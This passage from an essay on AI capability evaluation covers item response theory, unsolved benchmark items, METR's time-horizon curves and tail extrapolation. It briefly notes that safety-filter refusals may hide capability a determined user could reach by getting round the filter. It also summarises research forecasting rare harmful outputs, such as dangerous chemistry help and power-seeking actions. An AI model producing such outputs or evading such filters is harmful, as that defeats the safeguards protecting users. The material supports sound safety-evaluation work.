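Researchers remove such items because calibration can't estimate a finite difficulty for them. Calibration picks the values that make the observed results most probable. Suppose ten systems of ability 2 all fail an item with a discrimination of 1. The chance of ten failures is 28% if the item's difficulty is 4, 83% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 8, and it keeps rising towards 100% as the difficulty increases. The best-fitting difficulty is therefore infinite, which would mean that no system, however able, could solve the item.

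A prior assumption about which difficulties are plausible prevents this. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on 0. The smaller its standard deviation, the more strongly it pulls difficulty estimates towards 0. Here is the same item under four such priors, with the prediction each gives for a new system of ability 4.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | Predicted chance of success at ability 4 |
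|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 46% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 15% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 5% |

The evidence is the same ten failures in every row, so the change in the prediction from 75% to 5% comes entirely from the prior. A researcher can estimate the standard deviation from the spread of the other items instead of picking it by hand. But that assumes the unsolved item comes from the same distribution as the solved ones, and a tail task matters because it may come from a different one.

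The effect can be even larger in real data. *OpenGameEval* (2026) is a benchmark of programming tasks inside a game engine, and every system failed the same six core tasks, including a secret-door puzzle. With the priors used for the main results, these tasks had a difficulty of about 2.3 and a discrimination of about 6.3. Refitting the model with much looser priors raised the difficulty to about 11.8 and lowered the discrimination to about 1.3. Both versions predict that a system of ability 1 will fail. For a system of ability 3, the original values give a 99% chance of success, while the looser ones give about one chance in 93,000. Averaging over all the plausible values would make both predictions less extreme, but they would still be far apart.

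The looser priors hardly changed the tasks' difficulty ranking, so the researchers could fairly conclude that their own claims still held. They also noticed that under either set of priors, six of the twelve highest discrimination estimates belonged to unsolved tasks, although those tasks had not separated any of the systems. A shorter test built from the most discriminating items would have included those six tasks.

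Deleting the unsolved items avoids these problems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* started with 5,255 items and kept 5,067, after dropping unanswered items and those on which every system got the same result. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Bulut dropped the 27 issues that no run had resolved and fitted the two-parameter model to the other 473. Deleting such items does no harm if the aim is to rank existing systems, because an item that they all fail does not separate them. But it is a serious loss if the aim is to predict a decisive step, because the deleted items are the ones most like that step.

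An unsolved item may also be broken, with an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. The model that Mandujano Reyes used has a separate parameter for this, a ceiling on the success rate of even the most able system. But if no system has solved the item, a ceiling near zero fits the results as well as a very high difficulty does, so we can't tell from the results alone whether the item is broken or very hard.

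*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in which an AI agent has to find and repair security flaws in real software. Eleven agents tried each task four times. There were 20 tasks that no agent solved, although the researchers had checked that a reference solution passed every task. They then fitted a Rasch model, an item response model that gives every item the same discrimination. It placed 66 of the tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, meaning that it predicted this agent would fail them more often than not. Refitting the model to resampled data gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 tasks.

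So a test can have plenty of hard items. Every agent made the same number of attempts, so a Rasch model ranks the tasks purely by their total number of successes. The 20 unsolved tasks therefore rank as the hardest of the 66, and each of the other 46 has at least one success to help estimate its difficulty. The 20 all have the same record of no successes in 44 attempts, so the model can't rank them against each other, even though one might be slightly too hard for today's best agent and another far too hard.

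Some of the failures may not reflect ability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the AI provider's service declined the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it. That is reasonable when measuring how useful an agent is for defence. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, it would make a blocked task look hard, even though a determined user might find a way round the filter.

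### Many items but few systems

Adding items improves the estimates of systems' abilities, but a better estimate of an item's difficulty requires testing more systems. The formula for the error is the same, except that the sum runs over systems instead of items. With ten systems of ability 2, the standard error is 0.63 for an item of difficulty 2 and 2.4 for an item of difficulty 6, even if the evaluator knows the ten abilities exactly. Adding weaker systems would barely reduce the larger error.

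AI evaluators often have thousands of questions but only a few dozen systems, whereas a school examination may have fifty questions and thousands of pupils. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences by simulation, so they could compare the estimates with true values they had set. They based the simulated items and abilities on six widely used benchmarks, generated results from three common item response models, and tried four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks, and the methods that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers were too few to recover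 the item values well.

Sharma and colleagues had 29 systems. Depending on the random starting point of their calculation, between 14% and 26% of the items had an estimated discrimination above 5, which they cut back to 5. A larger pool does not necessarily solve the problem, since the unstable discriminations in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* came from halves of a pool of up to 192 systems.

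When every system above some ability passes an item and every system below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The hardest items are especially prone to this, because an item that only the strongest system has solved fits the pattern perfectly. A first success on a tail task is important news, but in a two-parameter model the prior still determines how sharply the estimated chance of success rises with ability.

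The safety study is useful here only for its statistics. Its eight benchmarks measure whether systems refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully and avoid harm that depends on context. A "difficult" item is usually a prompt that few systems handle safely, so even a perfect score would be no evidence about whether a system could carry out difficult laboratory or hacking tasks.

Other studies are more encouraging about small pools. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulties from 12 systems, and the estimates stayed stable when each system was left out in turn. Bulut simulated leaderboards with as few as 27 runs and recovered the true task difficulties with a correlation of 0.96, using a model that gives all tasks the same discrimination. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated tables with many missing results. In a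 cybersecurity example with a third of the results missing, ranking by simple averages correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking, while the two-parameter model recovered it perfectly.

These results are good evidence that item response models can rank systems, and that a dozen systems may be enough to rank ordinary items by difficulty. They are much weaker evidence about tail tasks. If all 12 systems fail an item, it stays unsolved when any one of them is left out, so leaving systems out can't measure how far the item is beyond their ability. In Kang's three examples with missing results, the hardest item's difficulty was no greater than the most able system's ability, and each system had between 200 and 1,000 trials on every item it attempted. An evaluator testing a decisive step has neither a system that able nor that many trials.

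### A few trials on one task

The evaluator could skip calibration and have the system attempt the decisive step itself. The statistics are then much simpler. If the system has a chance p of success on each independent try, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that n straight failures leave plausible:

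upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For results with some successes, the exact limits come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes.

| Successes | Trials | 95% limits on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | below 53% |
| 0 | 10 | below 26% |
| 2 | 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 20 | 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 0 | 100 | below 3% |
| 0 | 299 | below 1% |

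Each agent had at most four attempts at a CWE-bench task, and an agent that failed all four could still have a true success rate of one in two. With two successes in ten trials, the highest plausible success rate is about 20 times the lowest.

Failures on a very hard item are weak evidence of how small a system's chance of success is. A system with a 5% chance of success on each try will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, and one with a 0.5% chance will do so 95% of the time. Ten failures therefore do little to distinguish the two systems, although the risk from the pathway differs tenfold between them. A single success is much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely on any given try from the system with the 5% chance.

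Running 299 trials may be affordable for a short software task. In CWE-bench, an attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $3.87 on average, so 299 attempts would cost about $1,200. A laboratory step that takes several weeks would be harder to repeat 299 times, as would any task that needs a skilled person to supervise or grade each attempt.

Evaluators also learn little about other versions of a task by repeating one version. The decisive step in a real pathway could take many forms, depending on the materials, equipment or software. If a system always succeeds on 5% of these versions and always fails on the rest, an evaluator who picks one version at random and runs it 299 times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the success rate is below 1%. Trying 59 different versions once each would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. When the number of attempts is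 limited, it is usually better to try more versions of the step than to repeat one version more times.

### Adaptive testing and the items that don't exist

Supporters of item response models can reasonably answer the worry about precision by pointing out that a strong system doesn't have to take 1,400 easy items. Adaptive testing starts with a rough estimate of the system's ability, gives the system the item that provides the most information at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats, so a strong system quickly moves on to the hard items.

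Adaptive item selection works well for its usual purpose of estimating overall performance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that using about ten adaptively chosen items to estimate full scores on three benchmarks gave 18% to 34% less error than using ten random items, and cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. The advantage disappeared in longer tests, and with 50 items random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks. Bulut found that ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated 0.98 with those from all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

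An adaptive test needs fewer items partly because items vary in quality and it selects the most informative ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) examined how much information each item gave about a system of median ability. On several benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons, a small number of highly discriminating items supplied most of the information, and the vast majority supplied very little.

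All these studies evaluate a short test by how closely it reproduces the result of the full one. A selection of items can't contain more information than the whole bank, so if the bank measures strong systems badly, the best possible selection does too. In a bank of 90 items of difficulty 0 and ten of difficulty 4, all with a discrimination of 1, the ten hard items alone give a standard error of 0.63 for a system of ability 4. Adding the 90 easy items only lowers it to 0.49, so adaptive testing saves nine tenths of the work with little loss of precision. Without the ten hard items, the standard error would be 0.79 even if the system answered every item left in the bank, whatever their order.

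*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that its chosen items may not remain informative for future systems. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which applies adaptive testing to many benchmarks at once, acknowledges that long tasks may need abilities that its items don't represent well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also has too few very long tasks.

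Evaluators can also try to build the missing items. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *SecProbe* that the informative tasks an assessment needs "may not yet exist", and their framework generates new ones when the bank runs short. A team of AI agents builds a working program, plants security flaws in it and writes tests to check whether a repair blocks the attacks. Starting with 150 tasks, the researchers used this method to produce a bank of 353. They tested nine AI models, each with two sets of agent software, and the best combination fully repaired only 28% of the tasks, so the method can produce many hard items.

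SecProbe requests tasks whose difficulty matches the ability levels where existing tasks give little information and many current agents are concentrated. It gives almost no weight to levels above every current agent, so it does not aim for the hardest tasks. This suits comparisons of today's agents, and an evaluator worried about the next generation could change the weighting. But the framework would then have to predict a new task's difficulty from features such as program size. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) also calculates difficulty from the item itself. No one could check SecProbe's prediction until some system solved tasks at that level.

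Luo and colleagues also benefit because planting a flaw is easier than finding it, and the original secure program supplies a correct answer. An AI system can therefore write tasks that it might be unable to solve. Many decisive steps lack these advantages. A laboratory step, for example, has no planted answer, so someone has to know how the step works to write a realistic item about it, and checking a new solution may mean carrying out the procedure.

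## How the assumed curve decides predictions beyond the hardest items

An evaluator who can't build or run items as hard as the decisive step has to extend the fitted curve past the hardest item that any system has solved. Nearly all the examples so far have used the logistic curve, largely by convention. Psychometricians first used the normal curve, and the logistic became popular partly because it is easier to calculate. The two curves give almost the same predictions on ordinary items, but for a tail task the choice between them can change the prediction by a factor of ten or more.

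### Three curves that agree in the middle

Let g be the gap between a system and an item: the item's discrimination times the difference between its difficulty and the system's ability. In the earlier example of a system of ability 2 attempting a step of difficulty 6 and discrimination 1.5, the gap is 6. Here are three curves that turn the gap into a chance of success:

logistic: P = 1 / (1 + exp(g))

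normal: P = Φ(−g / 1.702)

Cauchy: P = 1/2 − arctan(πg / 4) / π

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. The constants 1.702 and π/4 give the three curves about the same slope at the midpoint, where the gap is 0.

| Gap | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 18% |
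| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% | 6.7% |

At a gap of 1, the choice of curve makes little difference to the prediction. At a gap of 6, the predicted success rate is about 1 in 400 on the logistic curve, 1 in 4,700 on the normal and 1 in 15 on the Cauchy. At large gaps, each extra unit divides the chance of success by about 2.7 on the logistic curve. On the normal curve, that factor grows with the gap and is about 11 between gaps of 6 and 7. On the Cauchy curve, doubling a large gap only halves the chance.

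Results on ordinary items give little evidence about which curve is right. The logistic and normal curves never differ by more than one percentage point. Even an evaluator who knew the gap between difficulty and ability exactly would need about 17,000 independent trials at a gap of 1 to have an 80% chance of telling the curves apart. At a gap of 4, about 1,600 trials would be enough, because one curve predicts twice as many successes as the other. The useful evidence about the tail therefore comes from very hard items, which are scarce.

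The Cauchy curve is easier to rule out, since about 250 trials at a gap of 2 would usually be enough, but the logistic curve could still be wrong at larger gaps. Suppose a system also has a 1% chance of getting any item right by some other means, such as a lucky guess or a flaw in the grading. Adding that floor to the logistic curve raises no prediction by more than one percentage point, but it raises the chance at a gap of 6 from 0.25% to 1.2%. If instead a step needs something that no current system can do at all, the true chance is zero and all of these curves overestimate it.

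Uncertainty about the item's difficulty also raises the predicted chance of success. If the gap is 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the average chance on the logistic curve is 1.4%, almost six times the figure for a gap of exactly 6. Most of that 1.4% comes from the possibility that the item is much easier than it looks. An evaluator who puts only the best guess of the difficulty into the formula will therefore tend to understate the risk, even with the right curve.

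### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure of AI progress shows how these problems play out in real data. METR uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. In one task, reworking software for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, that time is about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. The curve is

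P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the two-parameter logistic model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the system and not to the item.

METR can use human times to assign a difficulty to a tail task that no AI system has solved, such as one that takes a person 20 hours. Calibration on AI results alone can't give such a task a finite difficulty. But to use human times, METR has to assume that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, in addition to the logistic shape.

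There is little data at the long end of the scale to check either assumption. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of the test released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of these and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. The previous version had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the added tasks lowered the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

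The range widened again with a stronger system. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

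METR calculates the interval by resampling the tasks and attempts and fitting the same curve each time. The interval, though wide, therefore accounts for chance in which tasks were in the set, but not for the possibility that the curve is the wrong shape.

### Changing the curve for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR examined that possibility by refitting the results with other curves. One version gave all systems the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because even a very able system sometimes makes mistakes. Others used the Cauchy curve or a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and treats failure at a task like a death. METR also tried several smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices moved the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, and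 the new estimates generally stayed inside the existing interval.

That is fairly reassuring about the horizon, which sits near the middle of the curve. It says much less about tasks far beyond it. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes with the logistic curve, against about 11 hours and 68 minutes with the Weibull. Two points are enough to fix either curve. The logistic has a slope of about 0.6 when the logarithms are natural ones. The Weibull has the form P = exp(−(t/λ)^k), with k about 0.49 and λ about 23 hours. Extending both gives these predictions for Opus 4.6:

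| Human time for the task | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 56% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 32% |
| 200 hours | 16% | 6% |
| 2,000 hours | 4.5% | 0.01% |

The two curves are at most about five points apart for tasks of up to 30 hours, the longest in the data. For a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, their predictions differ by a factor of several hundred. Under the logistic curve, 50 independent attempts would very likely include a success, while under the Weibull curve the task is out of reach. METR doesn't publish predictions for tasks that long, and the size of the disagreement in the table is a good reason not to.

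METR also compared the curves on held-out data. It removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve to the remaining tasks and used the new fit to predict the results on the removed ones. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best. The ordinary logistic, the Weibull and one of the smoothing methods did about equally well, so the data can't distinguish between the two curves in the table.

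Even a clear winner would not have settled which curve to use beyond the hardest items, because every held-out family came from the same range of task lengths as the families that stayed in. The comparison therefore tests interpolation. A test closer to the decisive-step problem would be to hide every task longer than, say, four hours, fit the curve to the rest and measure how well it predicts the hidden tasks. Passing that test would still only support extrapolating a similar distance beyond the data.

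### How failures on easy tasks raise the estimate for hard ones

In one experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make a steep curve fit the data poorly, and the fitted curve is flatter as a result. A flatter curve gives lower chances of success on short tasks and higher chances on long ones. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve can be steeper, and the predicted chance of success on the 2,000-hour task drops from 4.5% to roughly 0.5% by METR's formula.

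So a ninefold difference in the prediction for a year-long task depends on how often the system fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. It's hard to see why it should. Occasional carelessness with trivial work doesn't make a system more likely to complete a very hard step, but the model's predictions imply that it does.

One of the main researchers behind the measure had warned of the same weakness in an earlier note. METR explains that the model has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, and a system that gets better at long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. A more flexible curve would fix this, but there are too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. In the note, the researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than one in a hundred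 of them broken or mislabelled. Measuring the length at which a system succeeds only 1% of the time would presumably take about as many tasks, all of them very long.

### Which tasks are in the set, and how long they really are

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a system might have seen them in training. Leaving these out changed most systems' horizons by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

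Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found that the high scores appeared legitimate. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at. These few long tasks, all of one kind, changed the estimate more than any reasonable change of curve did.

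The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high by chance. This stretches the top of the scale and makes strong systems' horizons look longer than they are.

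To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and projected the trend back to zero noise. With the ordinary logistic curve, this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment also brought the different curves closer together. But the method is an extrapolation, and METR says it can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent systems' horizons by 10% to 15%.

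Other corrections raise the horizon. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. If some people give up on a task, the average time of those who finish understates how hard it is. Including the failures raised systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as the usual spread between people, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

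None of these variations changed the doubling time (how long the best systems' horizon takes to double) by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate, so METR's trend is more reliable than its estimate of any single system's horizon. This is of limited help to a company with a dangerous-capability threshold, because it needs to know whether one system has crossed a fixed level.

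### Whether longer always means harder

The logistic shape can be exactly right and the extrapolation still fail, if human time stops tracking difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the straight-line assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their main model, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

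log-odds = α − βd

where α is the system's ability and d is the difficulty of the task. The difficulty is made up of a smooth function of the logarithm of human time, an adjustment for the family the task belongs to, and another for the task itself. The smooth function can bend, but it can't go down. Fitting it shows how AI difficulty really changes as tasks get longer.

Difficulty rose nearly in a straight line over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian's two new models had better average scores than their logistic baseline on all 12 measures of held-out prediction. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincided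 for the strongest systems.

People drew a straight line through the flat stretch for more than a year, even though that part of the range had plenty of tasks. The data contain no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for the line to continue past that point. If difficulty levelled off there, the logistic curve would give Opus 4.6 a 37% chance on a 2,000-hour task, the same as on a 30-hour one, instead of 4.5%. If difficulty rose more steeply, the chance would be lower than 4.5%. Both are plausible, because some year-long jobs are mostly a lot of month-long work, while others depend on colleagues, feedback and decisions that none of METR's self-contained tasks involve.

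The curve is also limited as a guide to any one task. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the system succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all systems. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have had identical results throughout, but 83% did. A predicted chance of 5% on a year-long task could therefore be an average over a few tasks that the system always completes and many that it never does, and the curve doesn't show which kind the decisive step is.

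METR has since extended its measurements and presented its latest evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the updated set includes much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that the best systems can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

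A working week is longer than any task in the January set, so without the new tasks, performance at that length would have to be extrapolated rather than measured. Adding longer tasks is the most convincing way to reduce uncertainty about the tail of the curve, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best systems would catch up with a tenfold increase in task length in about a year.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from their own tail

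All these methods fit a curve mainly to the middle of the data and then read off its tail. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of once-in-a-century floods, starts from the largest observations instead. Just as averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of the values, the largest values in big samples tend, under fairly general conditions, towards one of a few standard distributions. An analyst can therefore model the tail without knowing the shape of the rest of the distribution.

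In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI systems. A company may test a system on a few thousand queries before release and then receive billions from the public, so a harmful response that never appears in testing may well appear in use. The researchers wanted to forecast such responses from a small test.

The researchers began by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This can be measured even when it is tiny, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful output gives the chance of that output, without waiting for it to appear. For behaviours that can take many forms, they sampled answers repeatedly.

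They then converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and looked only at the highest-scoring queries. Theory suggests that, in the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line and extended it to the much smaller shares that matter when there are many more queries.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and that the highest is one in 10,000. Then −log p is 13.8 at the threshold for the top 1% and 9.2 for the highest query, so a tenfold rarer query divides −log p by 1.5. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase in rarity divides it by 1.5 again.

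| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

No query in the test came close to producing the behaviour, but the forecast for a million queries includes one that would produce it about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as giving help with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used in the test. Most of their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the value they later measured, and their method did better than one that assumed a log-normal distribution. A factor of ten is much smaller than the gap between the logistic and Weibull predictions for a year-long task.

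The same method does not work for a decisive step that no system has completed, even though both problems concern events too rare to show up in a test. The method relies on many similar queries, each with a measurable chance of producing the rare response, and the sizes of those chances show how quickly the tail thins out. A single hard task that no system has solved gives only zeros, with no sample of similar tasks to rank and no small probabilities to fit a line to.

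The two extrapolations also extend different quantities. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more queries, holding the system and the source of the queries fixed. A prediction about a decisive step has to extrapolate to greater difficulty than the data contain, and drawing more ordinary items from the same source doesn't add difficulty in any orderly way. Even for queries, the forecast depends on the source staying the same. Attackers who search for phrasings that work sample from a different distribution, and their worst query could be far worse than the forecast.

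Forecasts about queries are also easier to check. Each query costs little, so the researchers could run the larger number of queries and compare the results with the forecast. A forecast about a step that no system has completed can't be checked until one completes it.

The method might still help with steps that come in many versions. An evaluator with a thousand variants of a software task, and some successes on the easiest of them, could use the highest success rates to forecast how vulnerable the weakest of a hundred thousand real targets would be. This forecast matters when an attacker can choose among targets. It requires success rates precise enough to rank the top variants, and a set of variants that resembles the real targets, but evaluators have neither for most laboratory steps.

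## Why a general ability score misses narrow skills

A single ability score leaves out specific skills, even with the right curve and plenty of hard items. How much this matters for a decisive step depends on how strongly the skill that step requires correlates with the general factor.

### How the loading changes the tail

With a loading of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the general factor leaves over 36% of the variation in a skill. Suppose for now that this is all specific skill, with no error, and that it follows a normal distribution. For a system that stands at G on the general factor, the chance that its skill exceeds a level c is

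P(skill > c) = Φ((λG − c) / √(1 − λ²))

λ (lambda) is the loading, and both the skill and the general factor are measured in standard deviations from the average. Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given point.

Suppose a system scores 2 on the general factor and a step needs a skill of 3. With a loading of 0.8, the system's expected skill is 1.6, and systems at that general level vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.6. The step is 2.33 standard deviations above the expected skill, so the system has about a 1% chance of being skilled enough. With a loading of 0.95, the expected skill rises to 1.9, but the standard deviation falls to 0.31. The step is then 3.5 standard deviations above the expected skill, and the chance falls 46-fold, to about 0.02%.

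| Loading | Variation left over | Chance of exceeding 3, general factor at 2 | Chance of exceeding 3, general factor at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.0% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.02% | 32% |

For a system already at 3 on the general factor, raising the narrow skill's loading from 0.8 to 0.95 only doubles the chance that the system reaches the level needed. For systems with much lower general scores, the same change reduces that chance, and by a larger factor. The loading therefore matters most for systems whose general score looks well short of the level needed, which are the ones a company would most like to clear without further testing.

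An evaluator would need a very precise estimate of the loading to choose between the rows of the table. Suppose the correlation between a test and the general factor across 19 systems gives an estimate of 0.9. The 95% range runs from about 0.75 to 0.96, which includes both 0.8 and 0.95. With 200 systems it narrows to between 0.87 and 0.92, but the chance for a system at 2 still varies fourfold across that range. These ranges also assume that some systems do better on the test than others. If every system fails a step, there is no variation from which to estimate a correlation, and the evaluator has to use a loading from tests that seem related.

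Allowing for measurement error lowers the estimated risk. If 10 of the 36 percentage points are error, as in the earlier example, the chance that the system's underlying skill exceeds 3 falls from 1% to 0.3%. The risk rises with the number of skills that could cause harm. If 100 different narrow skills could each complete some harmful pathway, all with a loading of 0.8, and the parts not explained by general ability are independent, a system at 2 has a 63% chance of exceeding 3 on at least one of them, even though the chance for each skill is only 1%. With loadings of 0.95, the chance of exceeding 3 on at least one skill is 2%.

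### How strong the general factor is

The evidence for a strong general factor is good. Epoch AI compared how its benchmarks rank AI systems. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between two in different categories, so sharing a subject adds little. The median correlation between a benchmark and the overall index was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations aren't factor loadings, and they are a little high because every benchmark feeds into the index. If the lowest and highest were used as loadings, the chance in the example would be 1% and 0.006% respectively.

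Epoch AI gives two reasons for caution about these correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five systems in common, and some benchmarks include systems from many different years. A 2019 system will lose to a 2025 system on almost any test, which pushes correlations up. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.95 across all systems. Among systems from a single year, the standard deviation of general ability might be only a third as large, while specific skill varies as much as before. The loading in that group is then 0.71, and specific skill accounts for about half of the variance between systems. This matters because a company deciding about a new system mostly needs to know how that system differs from its contemporaries.

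Component analysis, another way to measure general ability, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum unrelated to the first, and so on. The first component serves much the same purpose as a general factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it captures about half the variation in the data behind the index, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar systems, which probably removed some real differences in specific skills.

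Epoch's second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to computer-use and agentic tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring systems on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title. A developer's priorities can apparently leave a pattern in the scores that the general factor doesn't account for.

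The general factor explains more of the variation in other data sets. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variation across 156 systems and 10 benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. The percentage depends heavily on which tests are included. Epoch's set includes video, computer use and a factory-building game, and scores on a narrower set of written tests would naturally correlate more strongly.

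In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined whether the general factor has weakened over time. He grouped systems by release date and ran a component analysis for each group on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Systems | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
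| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% comes from only four systems, too few for any significance test. In Krakauer's check with randomly shuffled scores from seven systems, the first component reached 64% about one time in 20. With four systems, chance alone would produce that figure far more often.

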